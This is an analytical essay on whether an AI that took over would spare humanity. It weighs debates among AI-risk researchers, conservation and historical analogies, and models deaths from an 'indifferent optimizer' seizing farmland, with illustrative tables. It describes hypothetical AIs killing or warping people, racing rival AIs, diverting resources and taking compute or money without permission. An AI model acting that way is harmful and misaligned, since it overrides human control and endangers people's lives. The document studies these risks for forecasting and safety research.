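An AI might also spare people for its own benefit, for instance if it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. Soares agreed that an AI might record people's brains and sell the records to aliens, but he didn't think people had this in mind when they asked why an AI wouldn't leave them alone.

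Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AIs, in which a side that delayed for a few days could lose much of what it was fighting for. A weak AI might also kill people to win power, and others might kill them out of impatience or dislike. He thought each of these was more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it did not care about them at all.

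The table gives invented examples of how much a one-month delay could cost an AI in different situations.

| Situation | Cost of a one-month delay |
|---|---|
| The AI has no rivals and does not mind waiting | One part in 60 billion |
| The AI has no rivals, but everything loses a tenth of its value to the AI for each year it has to wait | About one part in 114 |
| The AI is racing a rival, and the delay cuts its final share of resources from 50 to 45 per cent | One part in 10 |

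An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people would spare them if it were patient and had no rivals, but it would let them die if it were impatient or in a race.

Soares did not expect a long fight over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the cause of death Christiano considered most likely would not occur. But the winner would have no rivals and would have to give up very little to spare people, so the argument for extinction would depend almost entirely on the AI having no concern for them. Soares had called giving an AI even a tiny amount of lasting concern almost as hard as the entire problem of aligning it with human goals.

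Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected to the way Soares presented the danger. He argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If near-certain death is an exaggeration, claiming it is as misleading as a climate activist's claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares answered that he had only been explaining what a truly indifferent AI would do, and added a sentence to his post to make that clear.

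### What would the AI care about?

The two men continued the argument under another of Soares's posts. Christiano estimated that people would devote more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want. He found it strange to be confident that AIs would devote less than a trillionth, since developers train them to imitate people and to seem kind.

Soares doubted that people are kind in this sense. He thought they would rather change weaker creatures to suit their own tastes than give those creatures what they want, and that an AI might treat people the same way. It might replace them with improved versions, which he would count as killing them, or grant their wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. Christiano replied that someone who is trying to help will normally try something else on seeing that the recipients consider the help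 no better than murder. Soares then moved some way towards Christiano's view, and thought it more plausible that a misaligned AI would keep people alive but warp them.

Christiano made the stronger case about the resources an AI would need to spare humanity. His argument about kindness is weaker, because it generalises from one species to machines. But Soares had no example of a mind without any concern for weaker creatures, so the evidence did not justify near-certainty either way.

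Later writers tried to separate how little an AI would lose by sparing humanity from whether it would care enough to do so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky calculated that the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. He compared asking an AI to let that light through to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay. He also could not give $77 to everyone, since his money would run out after about two billion such gifts.

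One reader pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others objected that people would be asking an AI to let them keep what they already have, which is a more sympathetic request than asking for a gift. Yudkowsky's comparison refutes the claim that the size of the Solar System will protect people, but it doesn't show that an AI would have no concern for them.

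In his notes for Redwood Research (2025), Greenblatt roughly estimated an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least some small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough to stop industry from killing them. Together these give a chance of about 70 per cent that a small motive exists and is enough. Besides impatience and races between AIs, he worried that an AI might never get round to keeping people alive because it mattered so little to it, as often happens with low priorities in human organisations. A commenter who accepted his reasoning still put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

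### What people have done for endangered species

By 1980 only five black robins survived in New Zealand's Chatham Islands, and only one female was still raising young. A small team led by the conservationist Don Merton moved her eggs into other birds' nests so that she would lay more. More than 200 black robins are alive today, although most people have never heard of them.

Such rescues have made a measurable difference. In *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021), Friederike Bolam and colleagues asked experts how likely threatened species would have been to die out without help. From the answers, they estimated that conservation had prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions since 1993. Another 15 bird and mammal species had died out or probably had, so without conservation there would have been about three to four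 times as many extinctions. These estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened without help, and experts who work in conservation may overrate its effect.

Penny Langhammer and colleagues, in *The positive impact of conservation action* (2024), relied on data rather than judgement. They combined 186 studies, covering 665 trials, that compared places or periods with and without conservation. In two-thirds of cases, conservation improved the state of nature or slowed its decline. Researchers may publish successes more readily than failures, but the result supports Christiano's view that modest concern can save a weaker party.

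Money has not been the main obstacle. In 2012 Donal McCarthy and colleagues estimated that reducing the extinction risk of every species known to be threatened would cost $3.4 to $4.8 billion a year, or about one part in 20,000 of the world's economic output. Protecting and managing the most important sites on land would cost about $76 billion a year, or one part in 1,000. Langhammer and colleagues put the world's total spending on conservation at about $121 billion a year, or roughly one part in 900 of output. That is about a million times the billionth that Christiano thought an AI might have to give up.

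Yet people still allow extinctions that they could have prevented cheaply. Scientists had recommended breeding the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny Australian bat, in captivity while there were still enough to catch. The government did not approve an attempt until July 2009. The team that arrived in August found a single bat and failed to catch it, and nobody has detected one since. In 2012, Tara Martin and colleagues contrasted this with the response to similar warnings about the orange-bellied parrot. Officials acted quickly, and the parrot still exists.

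Much conservation funding goes to a few favoured species. Benoit Guénard and colleagues traced the funding of some 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years and reported in 2025 that about 83 per cent of it had gone to vertebrates. About 6 per cent of threatened species had received any of the money, while 29 per cent of it had gone to species that were not at risk. In 2020 United States agencies spent about $1.2 billion on endangered species, according to the Associated Press. About half went to salmon and steelhead trout, and $100 went to the Virginia fringed mountain snail.

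The writer Gwern Branwen made a similar point in reply to Yudkowsky's post, in the voice of a future AI that tells people they set aside only "occasional low-value fragments" for national parks and did little to save Neanderthals. Protected areas now cover about 17 per cent of the world's land, so "occasional" understates their extent, but the complaint about value is largely fair. In 2009 Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found that most countries' protected areas lay disproportionately on high, steep land far from roads and cities. For an AI that had not yet left the planet, Earth would be the most valuable place available, and the AI would start its industry there.

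Some of the reasons species were lost would not apply to people. Most of the lost snails and insects were unknown to anyone who might have saved them, whereas an AI would know that people exist. People are also a single species, while conservationists must divide their attention among tens of thousands. Two other reasons apply more readily. Conservationists often cannot stop companies from clearing a forest, and an AI that cared about people might likewise be unable to stop a rival that did not. Help for species also often came only after decades of decline, and a fast-growing AI industry might leave no time for help that came late.

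Concern can also vary greatly between individuals even when the average is low. Most people gave no thought to the black robin, but Merton devoted years of work to it. If there were many different AIs, a few might care about people as much as he cared about the robin, and they might have enough power to protect them. If a single AI controlled everything, people would have no such minority to rely on, and could only hope that the AI's own goals were mixed enough to include some concern for them.

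### Would being useful protect people?

People might not need an AI's concern if they could offer it something in return. A common objection is that people don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that ants could do a great deal of useful work, but nobody hires them because nobody can tell them what to do or promise to pay them. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, worth about $3. A colony of meat ants can move about 70 grams of meat a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria, so for $5 a day ants could sweep it more cheaply than a human cleaner. An AI could talk to people, so in this respect people are better placed than ants.

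Branwen objected that people can communicate with many animals, some of which understand payment, yet own them instead of trading with them. The dog that plays Lassie earns her trainer millions and is rewarded with a biscuit. Beekeepers breed bees for their own purposes, truck them around, take their honey and replace it with cheap syrup. Grace's argument explains why people don't pay ants, but people have every chance to bargain with dogs and bees and seldom do.

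Yudkowsky says people could trade with ants only if the two could communicate easily, the ants kept their promises and did some task reliably, and people couldn't build anything that did the task with fewer resources. He expects the last condition to fail for trade between people and a superintelligence. Grace says it may hold for some time, because an AI could become very powerful before it surpassed people at everything.

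Economists have a well-known argument that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

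Both countries save time by trading, even though Freedonia makes everything faster. But Yudkowsky notes that the calculation assumes both countries will continue to exist. If Freedonia could gain more by taking Sylvania's land than by trading, the hours saved would not protect Sylvania.

Horses in the United States lost the protection of being useful. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had made their work worth less than their feed. The country has more than 6 million horses today, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. Soares also argued that the remaining horses depend on human affection.

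The Cherokee are a closer test, because they could talk to the United States and make treaties with it. By the 1820s they had farms, a written constitution and their own newspaper, and in 1832 the Supreme Court upheld their rights against the state of Georgia. But settlers wanted their land more than their trade, and in 1838 the army forced about 16,000 of them to leave, of whom an estimated 4,000 died. British and French fur traders had treated many other Native peoples better when they relied on them for pelts, much as the rulers who needed workers had reason to keep their workers alive.

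Force is not always the easier option. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that an AI that attacked people would have to defeat them, break laws and norms that other AIs might value, and gain a reputation for violence, all for atoms it could find elsewhere. Small countries survive beside large ones partly for such reasons. The argument is strongest when several AIs of similar power watch one another and care how the others treat the weak. These deterrents would offer little protection against an AI that could kill everyone before anyone responded, or against AIs that agreed among themselves to ignore people.

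### A species can survive while its members die

The American bison is on the Red List as a surviving species, so a count of extinctions leaves it out, even though hunters killed tens of millions of bison in the 19th century. In 1889 the zoologist William Hornaday could account for only about 1,000. If there had been 30 million, about one in 30,000 survived. Ranchers and conservationists then bred the survivors, and North America now has several hundred thousand bison.

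If people survived a takeover in the same proportion, about 270,000 of the world's 8 billion would be left. That would probably be enough to continue the species, but more people would have died than in every war and famine in history combined. Bolam and colleagues counted a species as saved even if only a small population survived. Evidence that conservation prevents extinctions is therefore weak evidence that slight concern would prevent mass death.

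Greenblatt's early guesses, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, allow for this outcome. He put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, and the chance that everyone would die in that case at two-thirds. Together, these imply that a takeover would have about a one in six chance of leaving some survivors, but fewer than 80 million. He later lowered these figures.

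What an AI preserved could also depend on how many resources it would take. In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take less, and scanning their brains to run them as computer programs might take only a trillionth. He counts a scan as a death if the person would have objected to it. An AI that cared just enough to scan people might believe it had saved everyone, even though they would have lost their bodies and their planet.

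People often make a similar choice about animals. They kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, yet many of the same people would be sorry to see chickens or pigs die out. They don't have to give up anything to keep these species alive, because farmers breed more animals. Sparing the individual animals would mean giving up meat, which most people don't care enough to do. Christiano's argument avoids this difficulty only if an AI could spare every person while giving up almost nothing. If the AI's only concern for people were that humanity survive, it could keep a few thousand of them and would have no reason to give up even a little for the rest.

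## What would harm statistics look like if AI behaved like an indifferent optimizer?

An AI takeover could kill nobody, everyone, or all but a few thousand people, and there are no past takeovers from which to estimate the chance of each outcome. Forecasters of wars and epidemics usually fit a heavy-tailed curve to past death tolls and use it to estimate the chance of a larger one. Some researchers have begun to do the same for digital harm, but the method depends on assumptions that would not hold for an indifferent optimizer.

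### Reading off the tail

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) plots a curve of this kind for the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Half of those wars killed fewer than 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed about 16.6 million. Above 7,061 battle deaths, the curve is a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in the size of a war divides its frequency by the same number, about 3.4.

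Roughly 50 of the 95 wars passed that threshold, or 0.28 a year. The curve gives each of them a chance of (16.6 million / 7,061)^−0.53, or about 1.6 per cent, of killing at least as many soldiers as the Second World War. Multiplying the two numbers gives a 0.45 per cent chance of such a war each year, or one about every 220 years.

The formula also assigns probabilities to impossible wars. It gives a 0.017 per cent chance each year of a war with at least 8 billion battle deaths, although most people never serve as soldiers. More than two-thirds of that chance comes from wars with over 16 billion battle deaths, twice the number of people alive. The estimated exponent could also be off by about 0.07 in either direction, and that alone means the 0.017 per cent figure could be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.045 per cent.

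*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) applies the method to cyber incidents. It fits 10,000 power laws to resampled data on smaller incidents and extends them to losses 1,000 times those of the MOVEit breach, the largest incident in the data. Freitas-Groff tried something similar for deaths caused by AI. He combined the frequency of critical incidents with the probability, under various curves, that one would kill 8 billion people. His highest estimate was about 0.1 per cent over 50 years, and he called the exercise tenuous and the fit poor.

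### From 1 per cent of people to everyone

Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* also gives a power law for sudden catastrophes of all kinds, with a 2 per cent chance each year of losing at least 1 per cent of humanity and a 0.2 per cent chance of losing at least 10 per cent. Extending the power law to the loss of everyone gives 0.02 per cent a year, or 0.5 per cent over the next 25 years.

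That last step is hard to reconcile with human history. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and an extinction risk of 0.02 per cent a year over that time would give an expected 60 extinctions. Either the danger is recent or the curve bends downwards before it reaches events that kill everyone.

Steinhardt did not rely on the rule for AI. The historical record implied a 5 per cent chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and he expected AI to add 10 percentage points. He reasoned that AI, like past causes of catastrophe, can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate in large groups.

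A forecaster who cuts the curve off at the world's population must also decide what to do with the probability that lay beyond it. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, analysed epidemics from the past 2,500 years and warned that such diseases could threaten humanity's existence. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, showed that their formula had moved that probability to epidemics that kill almost everyone, and he saw no physical reason for this.

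He then compared other ways of ending the curve, using the same exponent and only epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. A sharp cut-off at 8 billion deaths gives an average of 18 million deaths per epidemic. Counting the probability beyond that cut-off as the probability that everyone dies raises the average to 30 million, although that probability is only about 0.14 per cent per epidemic. A curve that fades out gradually gives 12.5 million.

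We cannot tell from the record which of these is right. The first two differ only above about a billion deaths, and a set of 72 epidemics, the number Cirillo and Taleb used, would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including one that large.

### Which assumptions fail

Fitting a curve assumes that large harms come from the same process as small ones, so that data on small harms can help predict large ones. There is some evidence of this for wars. Clauset and colleagues found that in each further year of fighting, there is about a 10 per cent risk that yearly deaths roughly double and a 1 per cent risk that they rise tenfold or more. Their simulations produced too few large wars without this escalation, but could reproduce the sizes of wars between states when they included it. Large wars between states are also as likely to escalate as small ones.

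In civil wars, by contrast, fighting tends to die down once yearly deaths pass about 500, so extending the curve from small civil wars would predict too many enormous ones. Whether the curve holds for larger events therefore depends on what causes the harm.

An indifferent optimizer may cause no small disasters before a large one of the same kind. The Xerces blue butterfly survived until builders covered the last of its dunes, so the extinction record contained no warning of its loss.

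Forecasters also assume that events are independent and that the process behind them changes slowly or in known ways. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) let the number of epidemics per year vary, since it had varied ninefold, but kept the shape of the curve fixed. It left out epidemics after 1945 when fitting the curve, because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics ended. An AI's demand for land would meet neither assumption, because each year's demand would start from the previous year's, and people's defences would change as it grew.

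Calendar time may be the wrong measure of exposure. Steinhardt notes that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If danger rose with each doubling, the 20th century should have had far more catastrophes than earlier ones. He saw no sign of that in his data, but harm from an optimizer might well follow that pattern if it depends on how many resources the optimizer uses.

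### Demand, overlap and protection

An alternative is to start from the cause. The harm an indifferent optimizer does to people depends on how much of a resource it demands, how far that demand overlaps with what people need, and how much protection people have. In symbols, the share of their supply that people lose is

L = D × O × (1 − P)

where D is the AI's demand compared with the total supply, O is the part of that demand that falls on things people need, and P is the part of the overlap that laws, prices, force or the AI's own restraint hold back. People begin to die when L exceeds the slack, which is the share they can lose without anyone starving.

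Suppose an AI tries to take an area of land equal to 40 per cent of the world's farmland. Half of that area is desert and the rest is farmland, and governments block a quarter of its claims on the farmland. People then lose 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 15 per cent, of their farmland. If they could lose 50 per cent and still grow enough food, nobody starves.

Suppose the AI's only goal is to acquire farmland and nobody stops it. It starts with 10 per cent of all farmland, and its use grows by 10 per cent a year. Reaching 50 per cent takes ln(5)/ln(1.1), or about 17 years. The table assumes that people share the remaining food equally and that half the farmland is just enough to feed everyone.

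| Year | Farmland the AI uses | Share of people the rest can feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 100% |
| 17 | 51% | 99% |
| 20 | 67% | 65% |
| 22 | 81% | 37% |
| 24 | 98% | 3% |

No deaths are recorded for about 17 years, and then almost everyone dies within the next seven. There is no long series of small famines to fit a curve to.

Counting years without deaths would mislead forecasters further, because their estimate of the risk would fall as the danger approached. For past inventions that had looked threatening, Freitas-Groff used a standard formula that puts the chance of a first catastrophe at 0.5/(n + 1) after n cases without one. In this example, the formula gives a 10 per cent chance of deaths in the next year after four years without any, but only 3 per cent after 16.

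Blocking a fixed share of the AI's claims would only delay the deaths. Blocking half, for example, would delay the first deaths by about seven years, because demand doubles in that time. Reserving half of all farmland for people would prevent the deaths altogether, however fast demand grew, as long as somebody could enforce the limit.

### Would everyone share the same fate?

Suppose 1,000 towns each have a 10 per cent chance of destruction. If each faces a separate danger, such as a local fire, the number destroyed will almost always be between 70 and 130. If they all lie below one dam, there is a 90 per cent chance that every town survives and a 10 per cent chance that none does. The average loss is 100 towns in both cases.

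People facing a single powerful AI would be more like the towns below the dam, because its goals alone would determine how much land and energy was left for all of them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives a reason to expect one AI to dominate the others. Software can be copied perfectly and run on all available hardware, so a small lead in intelligence could compound. The paper adds that the risk of extinction could grow unnoticed before anyone died.

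This favours outcomes in which almost no one or almost everyone dies, much like Levin's forecast for a takeover. The probability distribution would have a lump at "everyone dies", which Corral considered unphysical for epidemics. An epidemic spreads from person to person and usually dies out before it reaches everyone, but an AI that took the farmland would not have to reach people individually.

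Outcomes might be spread more smoothly because people have unequal access to food. As Sen argued about Bengal, people can starve because they cannot afford food, even without a great shortage. If an AI bid up the price of farmland, the poorest people would probably go hungry long before half of the land was gone. The record would not stay empty for 17 years, and the early deaths would be a warning.

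Protection would also vary from place to place. Suppose the world has ten equal regions, each with its own AI and an independent 50 per cent chance of reserving enough farmland. The chance that all ten regions fail is about one in 1,000, and the chance that between three and seven fail is 89 per cent. With one AI for the whole world, the chance that every region fails is 50 per cent. Losses of large animals after people arrived also varied widely between continents.

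Several competing AIs would produce that spread only if they made different choices. If all ten regions used copies of one system, or if each AI had to match whichever rival took the most land, the regions' outcomes would be linked again. The number of independent decisions, which nobody knows, therefore matters more than the number of AI systems. Growiec and Prettner expect a lasting balance between several AIs to be bad for people's access to resources too.

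### One forecast from three categories

A forecaster can weight each category by how likely AI is to cause harm in that way, work out the loss under each, and add up the weighted losses. The numbers below are invented and are for a period of 50 years and a population of 8 billion.

| AI's harm resembles | Weight | Chance of a disaster | Share of people killed in it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
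| A natural hazard, such as random technical failures | 60% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| A targeted attack | 30% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| An indifferent optimizer | 10% | 10% | 80% | 8% |

The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 8, or about 0.96 per cent of humanity, which is 76 million people. The third category accounts for more than four-fifths of that loss. The next table shows the expected loss for other weights on the third category, with the remaining weight still split two to one between hazard and attack.

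| Weight on the indifferent optimizer | Chance of any disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 14 million |
| 1% | 8.4% | 20 million |
| 10% | 8.5% | 76 million |
| 30% | 8.8% | 202 million |
| 50% | 9.2% | 327 million |

The expected number of deaths rises more than twentyfold from top to bottom, while the chance that some disaster happens hardly changes. At a weight of about 2 per cent, the third category already accounts for half of the expected loss. Two forecasters could therefore agree about how often AI will cause disasters and still disagree widely about how many people it will kill.

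Waiting would not settle their disagreement quickly. Twenty years without a disaster would be almost equally likely under all three categories if the optimizer would do no visible harm in that time. With the weights in the first table, those 20 years would raise the weight on the optimizer from 10 to about 10.3 per cent.

Counts of past incidents can support only the first row. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues left bioterrorism out of their forecasts in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, partly because they would have had to model the capabilities and strategies of terrorist organisations. For the third row, a forecaster needs to know what the AI uses.

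### What should a forecaster watch?

The most useful figures would be the shares of land, energy and decisions that AI systems control, and how fast those shares are growing. These can be used to calculate how long a share would take to reach a given limit. The table gives the number of years until a share reaches 50 per cent.

| Share today | Growing 10% a year | Growing 30% a year | Doubling every year |
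|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 65 | 24 | 9 |
| 1% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| 10% | 17 | 6 | 2 |

A small share is not reassuring by itself, because a share of 0.1 per cent that doubles every year reaches 50 per cent sooner than a share of 10 per cent that grows by a tenth each year. Growiec and Prettner think that once machines can do all work, output could grow nearly as fast as computing power, which they estimate has historically grown by 20 to 30 per cent a year.

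A large share of resources under AI control is not necessarily harmful. Freitas-Groff compared AI with new species, governments, companies and past inventions. His estimates of the share of people's resources that AGI might come to control ranged from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages of about 16 to 26 per cent, while his average estimates of extinction risk ranged from 0.03 to 4 per cent. Governments and companies already control many resources, and most people still have enough to eat. An AI that manages a wheat farm and sells the wheat to bakers uses farmland but takes none of it from people. Harm statistics should therefore separate resources that AI systems manage for people from those they divert to other ends.

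Uses of land and energy also differ in how much they compete with human needs. A data centre that outbids households for electricity takes far more from people than one in a desert with its own solar panels. Prices of food, farmland and power would show this competition even where nobody publishes the shares of land and energy that AI uses.

Control over decisions is harder to measure, because people may sign whatever an AI recommends. A practical test is whether a person could still reverse a decision, and how long that would take. Growiec and Prettner think the pressure to hand over decisions may be strongest in the military, which already uses AI to identify targets. If people could no longer reverse decisions about farmland, a law that reserved half of it would offer little protection, even if the AI had not yet taken any.

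Incident counts are still worth keeping. They are the main evidence on technical failures. Incidents in which AI systems take computing power or money without permission would also be direct evidence of how much weight those systems give to other people's claims. But a drop in incidents would not show that the third category had become less likely.

### A model with no data to fit

One objection to the farmland model is that it only restates its assumptions. Its 17-year estimate follows from three numbers that nobody measured. The first deaths would come after about 22 years if the slack were 80 per cent instead of 50, and there would be none if demand levelled off at 40 per cent. The combined forecast is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Cutting the chance of a disaster in the third row from 10 to 1 per cent would reduce the expected loss from 76 million deaths to 19 million.

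Curves have the same weakness at the extreme. Corral concluded that estimates of the average toll from such small samples are only "a reflection of the properties of the ad hoc model chosen". But the curve for wars is at least based on 95 real wars, so it can be tested for sizes up to the Second World War, whereas the model of a misaligned AI can't be tested this way at any size.

The model's general form has some support from other species. The species–area relation also estimates harm from demand and overlap, and it roughly predicted the bird losses in eastern North America. But it does not predict how much an AI would demand or how well people would defend themselves.

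Epidemiologists also build forecasts from causes when the record is thin. Madhav and colleagues warn that curves fitted to sparse or under-reported history can mislead, so they simulated epidemics from factors such as the spread of viruses from animals, air travel and the quality of government. They estimated that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction*, an analysis of the historical record since 1900, gives a similar figure of 2.28 million a year for epidemics of all kinds, although the two estimates do not cover exactly the same diseases. Researchers can check epidemic simulations this way because epidemics keep happening, but they have no real AI takeover to compare with a simulated one.

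The model of demand, overlap and protection is therefore poor for estimating probabilities and more useful for deciding what to measure. Measurements of some of its inputs can show that the model is wrong before anyone dies. If AI systems' share of farmland and energy levelled off far below what people could spare, or if people kept the power to take resources back, the forecast of mass starvation would lose most of its support. The amount people could spare is the hardest input to measure in advance, because it depends on both how much food there is and who can afford it.
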